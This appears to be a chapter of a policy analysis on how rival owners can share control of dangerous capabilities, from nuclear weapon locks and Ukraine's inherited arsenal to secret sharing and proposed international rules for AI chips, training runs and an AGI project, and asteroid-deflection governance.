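A key held by one officer is poor protection against a crew that outnumbers him. In 1960 members of the US Congress visited bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe.

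These locks, known as permissive action links, sit inside the weapon and prevent anyone from arming it without the right code. The crew has the weapon, while a higher command keeps the code and sends it with the order to fire. Later models disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. Twigge and Scott report that the Thors never received such locks.

Some codes only prove that an order is genuine. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, describes how the Soviet General Staff at first gave its units codes to compare with those in any order they received. The weapons had no blocking device. Such a code protects against forged orders, but a crew that wants to fire without an order can ignore it. A lock inside the weapon stops that crew too, until it gets round the lock.

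The lock also depends on whoever sets the code. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer and authority on nuclear command, claimed in 2004 that the air force had once set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because its commanders cared more about launching quickly than about preventing unauthorized launches. The air force denies this. If Blair was right, civilian leaders believed they controlled a lock that the missile crews could open at any time.

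Soviet designers later caught up with the Americans. In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, Blair considers the Soviet command system's safety features often better than the American ones. But the designers had not planned for part of the country seceding with the missiles.

### Ukraine's inherited missiles

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left nuclear weapons in four new states. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads in Ukraine, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and about 2,600 shorter-range weapons. Ukraine's arsenal was the third largest in the world.

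Under an agreement that Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed in Minsk on 30 December 1991, the Russian president would decide on any use of the former Soviet nuclear weapons in agreement with the other three leaders, which gave Ukraine a formal veto. But the authority to launch lay with Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, and the marshal who commanded the joint forces, and the cables that carried their orders ran directly to Moscow. Ukraine held no key needed for a launch, so its veto would have worked only if Yeltsin chose to seek its agreement.

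The location of the codes mattered less than who commanded the people guarding them. According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, the codes for preplanned launches stayed in the rocket army's underground command centres, but nobody disputed that the authority to launch remained in Moscow. Many officers also still obeyed Moscow. In February 1992 six bombers took off from a base in Ukraine, flew to Russia and did not return. RFE/RL reports that civilian officials in the Ivano-Frankivsk region objected to the removal of weapons from a storage base there, at a time when some military units still answered to Russian commanders.

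Ukraine could not fire the missiles, but it could obstruct their removal. President Leonid Kravchuk stopped sending the shorter-range weapons to Russia in early 1992, saying he had no guarantee Russia was destroying them. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that he gave way in April under American pressure and that the last of them left in early May. Budjeryn points out that the host states could also have kept American inspectors away from the long-range missiles. For this reason, the United States accepted Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as parties to START, the treaty limiting such weapons, although it had wanted to deal with Russia alone.

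Specialists disagreed about how long Ukraine would have needed to gain full control. Blair (1993), in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash*, thought Ukraine might get round the Russian locks quickly if it seized the missile forces intact. It would then mainly have to program new targets, and the whole job might take several months. Time's *Arms Control* reported a fear that Ukraine was 12 to 18 months from cracking the codes that kept it from retargeting or firing the missiles. Senior Russian officers, also cited by Time, expected it to take six months to a year and thought Ukraine was most interested in the bombs and cruise missiles. The officers had a motive to raise the alarm, and none of these estimates is based on an actual attempt.

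Blair's estimate also assumed that Russia would let Ukraine work undisturbed, but Time reported that Moscow had hinted it might attack to prevent Ukraine from gaining control. Blair wrote that Russia had also removed guidance parts from the cruise missiles, so unlocking the warheads alone would not have made those missiles useful. NTI's *Risky Business* gives Budjeryn's view that Ukraine lacked the nuclear fuel industry to sustain an independent weapons programme.

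Blair proposed a form of joint custody in which Ukraine would move the warheads into depots on its own territory. American, Russian and Ukrainian inspectors would watch them continuously until they were destroyed, and similar teams would watch stored warheads in Russia and the United States. Ukraine could then have prevented Russia from using the weapons, and neither country could have put them back on missiles without the others noticing.

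The governments chose removal instead, and the last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States promised in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders. Ukraine could not yet fire the weapons it gave up, and Budjeryn does not think it had claimed ownership of them to keep a nuclear deterrent. But it had no means of enforcing the promise, which Russia broke in 2014, when it annexed Crimea, and again in 2022.

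### A secret that takes two of three owners

Two keys are enough for a 2-of-2 rule, but ordinary locks are a clumsy way to enforce other thresholds. Suppose the five owners want any three of them to be able to open a vault, but no two to be able to. Each of the ten possible pairs must then lack the key to a different lock, so the vault needs ten locks and each owner needs six keys. A 6-of-11 rule would require 462 locks and 252 keys for each owner. The cryptographer Adi Shamir used the 6-of-11 example in *How to Share a Secret* (1979) to introduce a mathematical method that gives each owner a single number.

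Take three owners, A, B and C, any two of whom should be able to recover a code. The code is 7. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Somebody picks a random number from 0 to 10, in this case 5, and uses it as the slope of a line, 7 + 5x. Each owner gets one point on the line:

| Owner | x | 7 + 5x | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
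| A | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 22 | 0 |

The code is the line's value at x = 0. If A and B meet, they see that the value rises by 5 between x = 1 and x = 2, so at x = 0 it must be 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

A alone knows only that the line has the value 1 at x = 1. If the code were 3, a slope of 9 would produce that share, because 3 + 9 is 12, which is 1 modulo 11. If the code were 10, a slope of 2 would do so. Each of the eleven possible codes fits A's share with exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so A learns nothing about the code from its share. Ukraine might have broken the Russian locks in a year or so, but A could not work out the code from its share alone, even with a faster computer.

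For a k-of-n rule, the line becomes a curve with k − 1 random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p),

where s is the secret and p is a prime number larger than both s and n. Any k points fix the curve, while k − 1 points fit every possible secret equally well. A 3-of-5 rule therefore uses a parabola. The owners who meet recover the secret from their shares yᵢ with

s = Σ yᵢ × Π xⱼ/(xⱼ − xᵢ) (mod p),

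where the product runs over the other owners present. For B and C this gives 6 × 3 + 0 × (−2) = 18, which is again 7 modulo 11.

The method also works for weighted voting. In Shamir's example, a company requires three shares to sign a cheque and gives its president three, each vice-president two and every other executive one. The president can then sign alone. The method enforces any allocation of votes equally well, including a bad one.

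The scheme has practical weak points. Whoever creates the shares knows the secret. An owner can also hand in a false share. If B gave 5 instead of 6, A and B would calculate 8 and the lock would stay shut. Cryptographers have since found ways to detect false shares and to create a secret jointly, so that nobody sees all of it. Another danger is that once the owners combine their shares on a computer after a successful vote, whoever controls that computer can copy the code and never needs their consent again. Some newer methods avoid this by letting owners use their shares without combining them.

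Splitting of this kind helps protect the internet's root zone, the top-level directory that computers use to find websites by name. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, signs the directory with a secret key so that nobody can forge entries. It keeps the key in secure devices at two American sites. At each site, seven outside volunteers have access to the cards that switch the devices on, and at least three must normally take part. Seven other people each hold part of the code that unlocks the backups, and any five can restore the key.

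These key ceremonies take place about four times a year, and two went wrong in 2020. In February a locksmith had to drill into a safe that would not open, which delayed the ceremony by several days. In April the pandemic prevented travel, so volunteers mailed their keys to the staff, who carried out the ceremony while others watched online. Rival governments sharing a weapon probably would not trust the host as much as these volunteers trusted the staff.

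### What a key cannot do

Keys and shares work well against an unauthorised start, but they cannot make an unwilling owner act. Britain could not have forced an American officer to turn his key. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the five owners could act despite one or two refusals, provided three willing owners can reach the weapon. But the weapon's host can stop them by closing the road, cutting the power or wrecking the machine, even if it holds no share.

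The host therefore has something close to a veto, regardless of the agreement's terms. If the weapon is in one of the five owners' countries and that owner blocks every strike it disagrees with, a strike needs the votes of the host and any two others. With the error rates used earlier, the chance of acting on a real threat drops from 94% to 78%. A second weapon in another owner's country would raise it to 92%, because both hosts would then have to object to block a majority, but it would also give a second government a weapon to seize.

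Under a reverse vote, an owner could not block a strike by withholding its share. However, the vote could lead to a strike on a false alarm, and the host could still disconnect the machine.

Keys also cannot stop an owner that has built a substitute. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through a company called Urenco, under a committee that decides unanimously. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the Dutch partner. In 1975 he went home with designs for its uranium-enriching centrifuges, which became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. Each of the three governments could have vetoed an export to Pakistan, but that power did not cover copies. Copies and substitutes are also a problem for proposals to split an AI model's weights among several owners or to make AI chips stop without a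 renewed licence.

### How much time the others have

Locks and locations can delay a seizure, but the delay is worth only as much as the other owners make of it. Suppose that the host would gain 10 by getting the shared weapon to work for itself and lose 30 if the others stopped it first. Seizure then pays only if it has more than a 75% chance of success. If the others have the same chance of stopping it each month, that chance depends on how long the work takes:

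| Months needed to make the weapon work | Chance of success if the others stop it with probability 10% a month | Chance of success if the probability is 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 12 | 28% | 89% |
| 24 | 8% | 79% |

A lock that takes three months to break is enough to make seizure not worth attempting if the other owners are willing to act, but when they are as reluctant as governments were over North Korea, even two years is too short.

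The voting rule affects that monthly chance. If the host seizes the capability and can veto the response, the others have to act outside the agreement or not at all. If the agreement suspends the host's vote, they can at least use the time the lock gives them. Grounds for suspension such as a broken seal or soldiers inside the plant would also be harder to invent than most grounds for excluding a rival.

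A vote can bind the owner hosting the capability if the other owners would notice a seizure in time to stop it, or if the host would be left with something useless, such as a device it has too few key shares to unlock. A vote does little to restrain an owner that can seize a working weapon overnight or already has its own.

When Acheson dismissed the veto clause in 1946, the Soviet Union did not need to seize an international plant because it was building its own. His consultants, Barnard and colleagues, had seen the danger that a country could do this. They wanted the international authority to take control of uranium and thorium before doing anything else, since a government without ore cannot make a bomb. But by the time they reported in March 1946, the Soviet Union had already secured uranium from Czechoslovakia.

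## Rules proposed for shared control of advanced AI

Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium ore in advanced AI. Developers train the most capable systems on thousands of specialised chips, so states that jointly controlled the chips could decide who trains what. Researchers have proposed several ways to share that control, and three of the proposals are detailed enough to work out who could start a project, who could stop it, and what would happen if the owners disagreed.

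### Chips that obey signed rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to AI chips, inside a tamper-resistant case. It would check what the chip was computing and block anything that broke a set of rules. For example, it might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. Nobody would vote on individual projects, and a company could start any computation the rules allowed.

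The rules would change only if every member of a small group of major states or blocs signed the new version with its own cryptographic key. Aarne and Petrie call these members approvers. Each version would expire, for example after three months, because some owners would otherwise never install stricter rules. If the approvers could not agree on a new version in time, a majority of them could extend the current one. Without a majority, the chips would lock or switch to basic rules that allow only limited uses, such as small computations.

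Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and the European Union. All three must sign to change the rules, but any two can sign to keep the existing rules in force. One government can therefore block a change without shutting anything down. If two refuse to sign, every chip in the system shuts down.

A government could not leave the agreement quickly, because its existing chips would keep enforcing the rules. It would have to start producing chips without the extra processor, which would give the others time to react. When Aarne and Petrie wrote, no state could make the most advanced chips entirely at home. They also suggest a safeguard for governments that suspect a hidden back door, with much the same purpose as the Thor missiles' two keys. Two rival blocs would each supply one of the two processors in every device, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

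### The case against k of n

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting k of n votes change the rules, with more votes for some states than others and perhaps a few for multinational companies. They object that the winning side could write rules against a single state, such as rules that slow down a type of chip only that state uses or put pressure on a leading AI developer to share its technology. They see no clear way to guarantee neutral rules, so they expect every major state to demand enough votes to block a change, which would in effect give each of them a veto.

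The paper gives the number of votes needed to block a change as n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass the change. This is one too few. If a change needs 67 votes out of 100, a state with 33 cannot block it, because the others have exactly 67. The state needs 34, or n − k + 1. The error does not affect the paper's argument, but a government that relied on it in negotiations would be one vote short of a veto.

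The argument is more convincing as a prediction of what great powers would accept than as a reason to give them a veto. Aarne and Petrie concede that letting a supermajority overrule one state could be useful if that state was gathering too much power. They think states might agree to this if they were unsure which of them it would be used against, but the United States and China are unlikely to be unsure.

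Unanimity also makes new restrictions harder to adopt. Every approver must consent, so the one least worried about a danger sets the limit for all of them, and a larger group is more likely to include a government that is not worried. If each approver, like each of the five owners, independently recognises a real danger with probability 0.8, two approvers would agree to restrict it 64% of the time, three 51% and five only 33%. Bostrom and colleagues described this problem.

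More approvers would also slow agreement, which matters because the rules may need frequent changes. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping the group small and letting the smaller states share one signature as a bloc. That should save time in the main negotiation, although the bloc's members would still have to agree among themselves before signing.

### A veto that stops the machines

Aarne and Petrie consider a more radical version without the extension rule. If any approver refused to sign, AI development would stop everywhere when the current rules expired. They say one could see this as an advantage, because AI development may put all of humanity at risk and should perhaps continue only while every major stakeholder consents.

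This version still requires every approver to sign, but the default is now to stop rather than carry on, so the most cautious approver decides. Suppose three approvers each have a 10% chance of wrongly refusing at each renewal of the rules, and their errors are independent. At least one would wrongly refuse 27% of the time. With four renewals a year, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year is 72%.

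A complete shutdown would also disable chips that run existing AI systems, some of which may be critical. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the veto would work better if designers could separate research chips from the rest. A veto would then stop research, while the other chips fell back to a basic rule set that allowed ordinary uses. They compare this rule set to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take those uses away. However, the rule set would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology. Aarne and Petrie also expect major states to reject any arrangement that could keep them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

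The other danger is hostage-taking, in which an approver demands concessions in return for its signature, much as Hungary was suspected of doing over aid to Ukraine. An approver that had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips could do far more damage, because its refusal to sign would disable everybody else's chips while its own kept running.

### How a government could abuse an extension

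Extensions remove much of this leverage but allow a new kind of cheating. Suppose all the approvers agree on stricter rules after learning of a new danger. If an extension needs only one signature, one government can secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centres, because the chips there cannot detect that a newer version exists.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes it harder to keep the old rules going in secret, but easier to hold other governments hostage by refusing to sign, which locks all the chips. If an extension needs e signatures out of n, it takes e governments to extend the old rules secretly and n − e + 1 to lock the chips. Either abuse takes three governments if three of five approvers must sign, and two if two of three must sign.

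With only two approvers, no signature threshold prevents both cheating and one government locking every chip. If one signature is enough, either government can cheat, and if both must sign, either can cause a lockout by refusing. This would be a serious problem for an agreement between the United States and China alone.

Aarne and Petrie suggest technical remedies. Chips could report which version they were running and block any return to an older one, but a government could move some chips to a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver's key could sit inside a tamper-resistant processor that numbered everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of such a system to further research.

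Aarne and Petrie also doubt that locks are the best solution. Without locks, the chips would only report their activity, and if one side cheated, the other could drop its own restraint at once. If the rules were locked, the honest side would remain bound while its rival pulled ahead, and the rival could refuse to sign the update needed to release it. They conclude that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, provided that full compliance would be enough to deal with the dangers.

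Either kind of agreement depends on what governments think they would gain from a race. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep two rivals in an agreement, assuming that neither values victory at much more than 1.5 times the present balance of power and that whoever defects first has at most a 75% chance of winning. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, defecting is worth up to 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125 times the present balance, before the risk of catastrophe is included. A risk of about 11% cancels that advantage. The result depends heavily on how much leaders want to win. A government that valued victory at three times the present balance would be deterred only by a risk of about 56%.

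### Two states and a thirty-day emergency power

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks until doing so is safe, which they think could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards such AI as a threat to human survival.

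The draft treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission, and smaller ones do not. Companies were already training models above the 10²⁴ limit in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, used about three times that amount. Owners would have to keep any computing cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in a declared building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

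Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an Executive Council. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would run the system from day to day, but either state could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that these two countries already dominate AI, and that a small council can change the rules faster.

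A developer must have written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the site before starting a run that needs permission. This is a 2-of-2 rule, so either state can prevent the run by withholding approval. The Director-General could allow exceptions to the limits for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but either state could veto them.

Stopping a run that has already begun is harder. The technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. But a pause is one of the technical body's decisions, so on a literal reading the United States could veto a pause in an American run. Inspectors cannot withdraw their approval under the article on training either. If the drafters want one state to be able to halt a run that alarms it, they should say so.

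If waiting for negotiations would be a security risk, the draft gives the Director-General emergency power to immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Speed matters because Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s can complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week. At that rate, 1,600 H100s could complete the largest permitted run in the same time, so a developer could finish several during a month of negotiations over a lower limit.

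An expiry date limits the harm from a false alarm, because an unnecessary restriction lasts only a month. It also means that a necessary one ends after a month if either state disagrees. The draft leaves two points unclear:

- Each state can veto the technical body's decisions, but the draft does not specify whether it can veto an emergency change before the thirty days are over. If it can, the power may be useless in a dispute.
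- Nothing in the article that creates the power prevents the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31. The council can recall the Director-General, but if that takes consensus, one state could protect an official who kept renewing a measure the other opposed.

If the council cannot agree, the existing limits remain. At first this favours caution, because the ban stays in force. But Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. If that continued, after two years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. An unchanged limit would therefore allow more capable models each year.

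For this reason, the treaty would also ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be controversial, and say they normally consider such bans a bad idea. If training methods improved anyway, through secret research or otherwise, the council would have to keep lowering the limit, and either state could refuse. The less worried state would then set the limit, as under Aarne and Petrie's signing rule.

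The inspection rule is probably the weakest part of the draft. A challenge inspection of a suspected secret site needs the consensus of the council, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own territory, where the undeclared data centres most worth inspecting would be. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless its own council votes to stop it.

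Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, both governments would look for violations alongside the council, using their own satellites and intelligence services. They would also receive everything the technical body learned. Treaty members would offer asylum to people who reported violations. If one government caught the other cheating, it would have to decide how to respond, much as Acheson expected in 1946.

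Another objection is that the treaty would leave existing chips in place, so a government that abandoned it could quickly resume training. Scher and colleagues reply that destroying the chips and the industry that makes them might give the world a decade or more of warning, but would also take away useful AI systems. They prefer to gather the chips at a few declared sites, where other states could watch and, if necessary, disable them. The host could seize the sites first, so this works only if the other states can act quickly.

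The treaty would also give two governments great power over everyone else. Other states could join the council's discussions by invitation, but could vote only if the council admitted them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They think the danger would be greater without a treaty, because control over superhuman AI might fall to one to ten people at a private company. In mid-2025, they did not think either government was worried enough to sign.

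### Fifty-two per cent and nine founders

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of democracies jointly build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The paper models the project on Intelsat and describes the proposal as work in progress.

The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training advanced models outside the project, and votes would follow equity:

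| Holders | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, meaning those that respect the limits on training | 10% |
| Other buyers, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone and block any it opposed. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

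If all the equity carries votes, the United States and the other eight founders together have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision without votes from other holders. If only five of the eight agree, and each holds an average share, they and the United States have about 61% and need another five or six percentage points from other holders. The United States can block a major decision alone, and any four of the other founders can block one together, however small their shares. All the other holders together have 33%, just short of enough to block, so they would need the support of at least one founder.

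Forethought's list of major decisions includes the choice of company to build the AI, the values it should follow, the release of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and changes to the treaty. Starting or pausing a training run is not on the list, although the members would have to agree on a general safety policy by a two-thirds vote. Within that policy, the United States could apparently decide alone when to start and whether to slow down. Permission for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project is not on the list either, so the United States might also be able to exempt an American company from the ban.

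The draft treaty that accompanies the proposal omits the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. Major decisions need only two thirds of the votes, so the outcome can depend on how votes are counted. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote, and the treaty leaves unclear whether their shares count towards the total.

If companies bought the whole 23% and it dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. That is just above two thirds, so it could take every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty. The American share would reach exactly two thirds if 22 points dropped out, because 52 is two thirds of 78.

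The United States might start with such a majority. Forethought wants the 23% to be sold in stages, and if unsold equity does not count, the American share is 67.5% on the first day. The 10% for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, since the draft describes influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of those countries would not be members. In that case, the United States would have the majority if only 12 more points carried no votes.

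If the companies' 23 points stay in the count, they have the same effect as permanent no votes, and the United States would need nearly 15 of the 25 points held by other countries. Because the text lacks a sentence saying whether the companies' points count, it is unclear whether the United States needs most of the other countries' points or none of them. Restoring the requirement for six founders would solve the problem, because the United States would then need five partners however the votes were counted.

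### Kill switches and split weights

Forethought recognises that votes would not restrain the United States if it took over the data centres, half of which would be on American soil. Its proposal therefore gives the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches. If each leader can use one alone, the project can continue only while all nine founders are willing, and New Zealand has as much power to stop it as the United States.

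This low threshold for stopping makes some sense, since the owners can restart a data centre but cannot undo the release of a dangerous model. It would also cause many needless stops. If each of the other eight founders independently believed one in ten false reports of an American takeover, at least one of them would stop the project after 57% of such reports. The proposal has no rule for restarting. If restarting required six of the nine founders, any four could make a brief pause permanent or demand something in return for ending it.

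The founders would also split the encrypted weights among themselves, if this proves technically feasible, and six of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Secret sharing with equal shares would enforce this rule, but it would also let six of the other eight founders decrypt the model without the United States, even though American votes could block any decision to release it. To extend the American veto to the weights, Forethought would have to make the American share necessary for decryption.

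Splitting the weights would do little to protect them in a running data centre, because computers generally have to decrypt a model to use it. The kill switches are meant to guard against a seizure there, but half the machines they control would also be in the United States, where soldiers could try to disconnect them. The draft treaty includes neither the switches nor the split weights.

Forethought defends the large American share as necessary to get the United States to join. It thinks the most likely alternative is that the United States dominates AI without any partners. The other countries would have something to offer, including money, researchers and chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands and Japan, for instance, could threaten to withhold that equipment. Forethought admits many such threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

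China could buy equity and join, but it would not be a founder. Countries outside the project that stopped training advanced models would receive some equity and cheap access to its AI, while those that refused would lose all trade in AI products. These terms would be a bad deal for a government that thought it could win a race. Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. The proposal is most likely to restrain the United States' allies, which would probably have been the easiest countries to restrain without it.

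### What governments have agreed to

At a summit in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two official statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing uses "AI". Both governments expected the next round of talks in November.

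The planned U.S.-China AI incident channel could become part of an automatic trigger, but it does not yet have a defined triggering event or a required response. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not made public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

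Experts disagree about where that threshold might lie. Triolo thought a likely trigger for a call was an AI agent breaking into a website in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, a harmless break-in would not lead to a call. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most the two countries could manage.

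On 16 November the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again three days later in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two leaders had reached a more specific understanding that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included it. By late November neither government had explained how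 it would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Even a written promise of this kind would leave American and Chinese officers each deciding about their own country's weapons, so control would not be shared. Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

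The United Nations has no power to start or stop AI projects. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which only assesses evidence, and a forum for governments to discuss AI.

All three proposals would require the American government to accept rules it could not change alone, at least for some decisions. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. He and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

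| Arrangement | Who can start | Who can stop | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie, with extensions | anyone whose computation follows the signed rules | enough approvers to prevent a majority from extending the rules | a majority can keep the current rules going; otherwise chips lock or fall back to basic rules |
| Aarne and Petrie, without extensions | anyone whose computation follows the signed rules | any approver, once the current rules expire | chips lock or fall back to basic rules |
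| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors together, for runs that need permission | either state before a run begins; afterwards the technical body, unless a state vetoes the pause | existing limits remain; emergency changes lapse after thirty days |
| Forethought, proposal | the United States for training; for deployment, two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | any founder, if each can use a kill switch alone | training continues if the United States wants it to; new models stay undeployed |
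| Forethought, draft treaty | the United States for training; for deployment, two thirds of votes, which the United States may hold alone | the United States | training continues if the United States wants it to; new models stay undeployed |
| US–China talks and incident channel | each government separately | each government separately | each government continues as it chooses |

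## Shared defences: asteroids, climate intervention and AI-run protection

The AI agreements would mostly stop people from building something. A shared defence requires action, sometimes at short notice, and that action can harm states it was meant to protect. Governments have gone furthest with asteroids, where they have already agreed on numerical thresholds for issuing a warning.

### The deflection dilemma

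Deflecting an asteroid takes little force if the push comes early. A slight change in speed makes the asteroid reach Earth's orbit a few minutes early or late, when Earth is not in the way. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, give a rule of thumb for moving its closest approach by one Earth radius:

Δv = 3.5/T centimetres per second,

where Δv is the change in speed and T is the number of years between the push and the approach. Ten years ahead, 0.35 cm per second is enough. In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft crashed into an asteroid about 170 metres wide and changed its speed by roughly 0.27 cm per second.

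In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) warned that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. They put the odds of discovering a large asteroid on course for Earth during the 21st century at about 1 in 5,000, or 1 in 500,000 a year. If the yearly chance of misuse created by a stock of deflection devices were higher than that, the stock would do more harm than good, even if it stopped every natural impact. Sagan and Ostro thought the chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher.

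Sagan and Ostro recommended searching for asteroids but building the means to deflect them only after finding a dangerous one. Astronomers would probably have decades of warning, so waiting would add almost no risk. This advice works less well for comets from the outer solar system, which may give only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against those was beyond the world's means anyway.

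Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* takes the opposite view. The usual reply to Sagan and Ostro is that misuse would be slow, visible and hard, and Byers and Boley's formula supports this. Suppose an asteroid is due to pass Earth at the Moon's distance, about 60 Earth radii. To make it hit Earth in ten years, an attacker would have to change its speed by about 21 cm per second, nearly eighty times the change DART achieved. A kilometre-wide asteroid is also some 200 times heavier than DART's target, so the attacker would need well over 10,000 DART-sized impacts. A 1% error in the push would shift the arrival point by more than half of Earth's radius, so nobody could aim at a particular country. Other states would have years to notice and push the asteroid away again.

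Sagan and Ostro conceded that many countries would be observing an easily deflected asteroid, and that moving it would take several nuclear explosions, which others might detect. But they doubted that every country would share its data, or that anyone would pay to watch for explosions 300 million kilometres away.

The reply is convincing for governments that want a usable weapon, because a missile is faster and can hit a chosen city. It is weaker for the people Sagan and Ostro feared most, who would want to kill indiscriminately and might have nuclear explosives. Sagan and Ostro calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer one known asteroid, 1991 OA, into Earth in 2070. The danger therefore comes mainly from nuclear devices, so joint owners have good reason to control them much more tightly than spacecraft like DART.

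### The warning network and the planning group

After an asteroid about 19 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people, the UN General Assembly backed the creation of two bodies. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) connects observatories and astronomers, who must share what they find. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies, including those of the United States, Russia and China, to plan how to respond to an asteroid threat.

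SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out the numbers that its members accepted in 2017:

| Step | Size of object | Chance of impact | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | over 10 metres | over 1% | any |
| Governments start preparing on the ground | over 20 metres | over 10% | within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | over 50 metres | over 1% | within 50 years |

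The 1% figure is a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. It makes sense if missing a real impact would do at least 99 times as much harm as a needless warning, which seems a safe assumption when the warning leads only to meetings and more observations. The threshold for preparing on the ground is higher because astronomers need to know the asteroid's path better before they can tell which places are at risk.

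Under SMPAG's *Terms of Reference* (2019), the steering committee has one delegate from each member and decides by consensus, except when it confirms its chair by simple majority. Each of the twenty agencies can therefore block a recommendation. This veto is fairly harmless because the recommendations are not binding. Governments decide whether to fund the options SMPAG proposes, and they can launch a mission without its recommendation.

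### What happened with 2024 YR4

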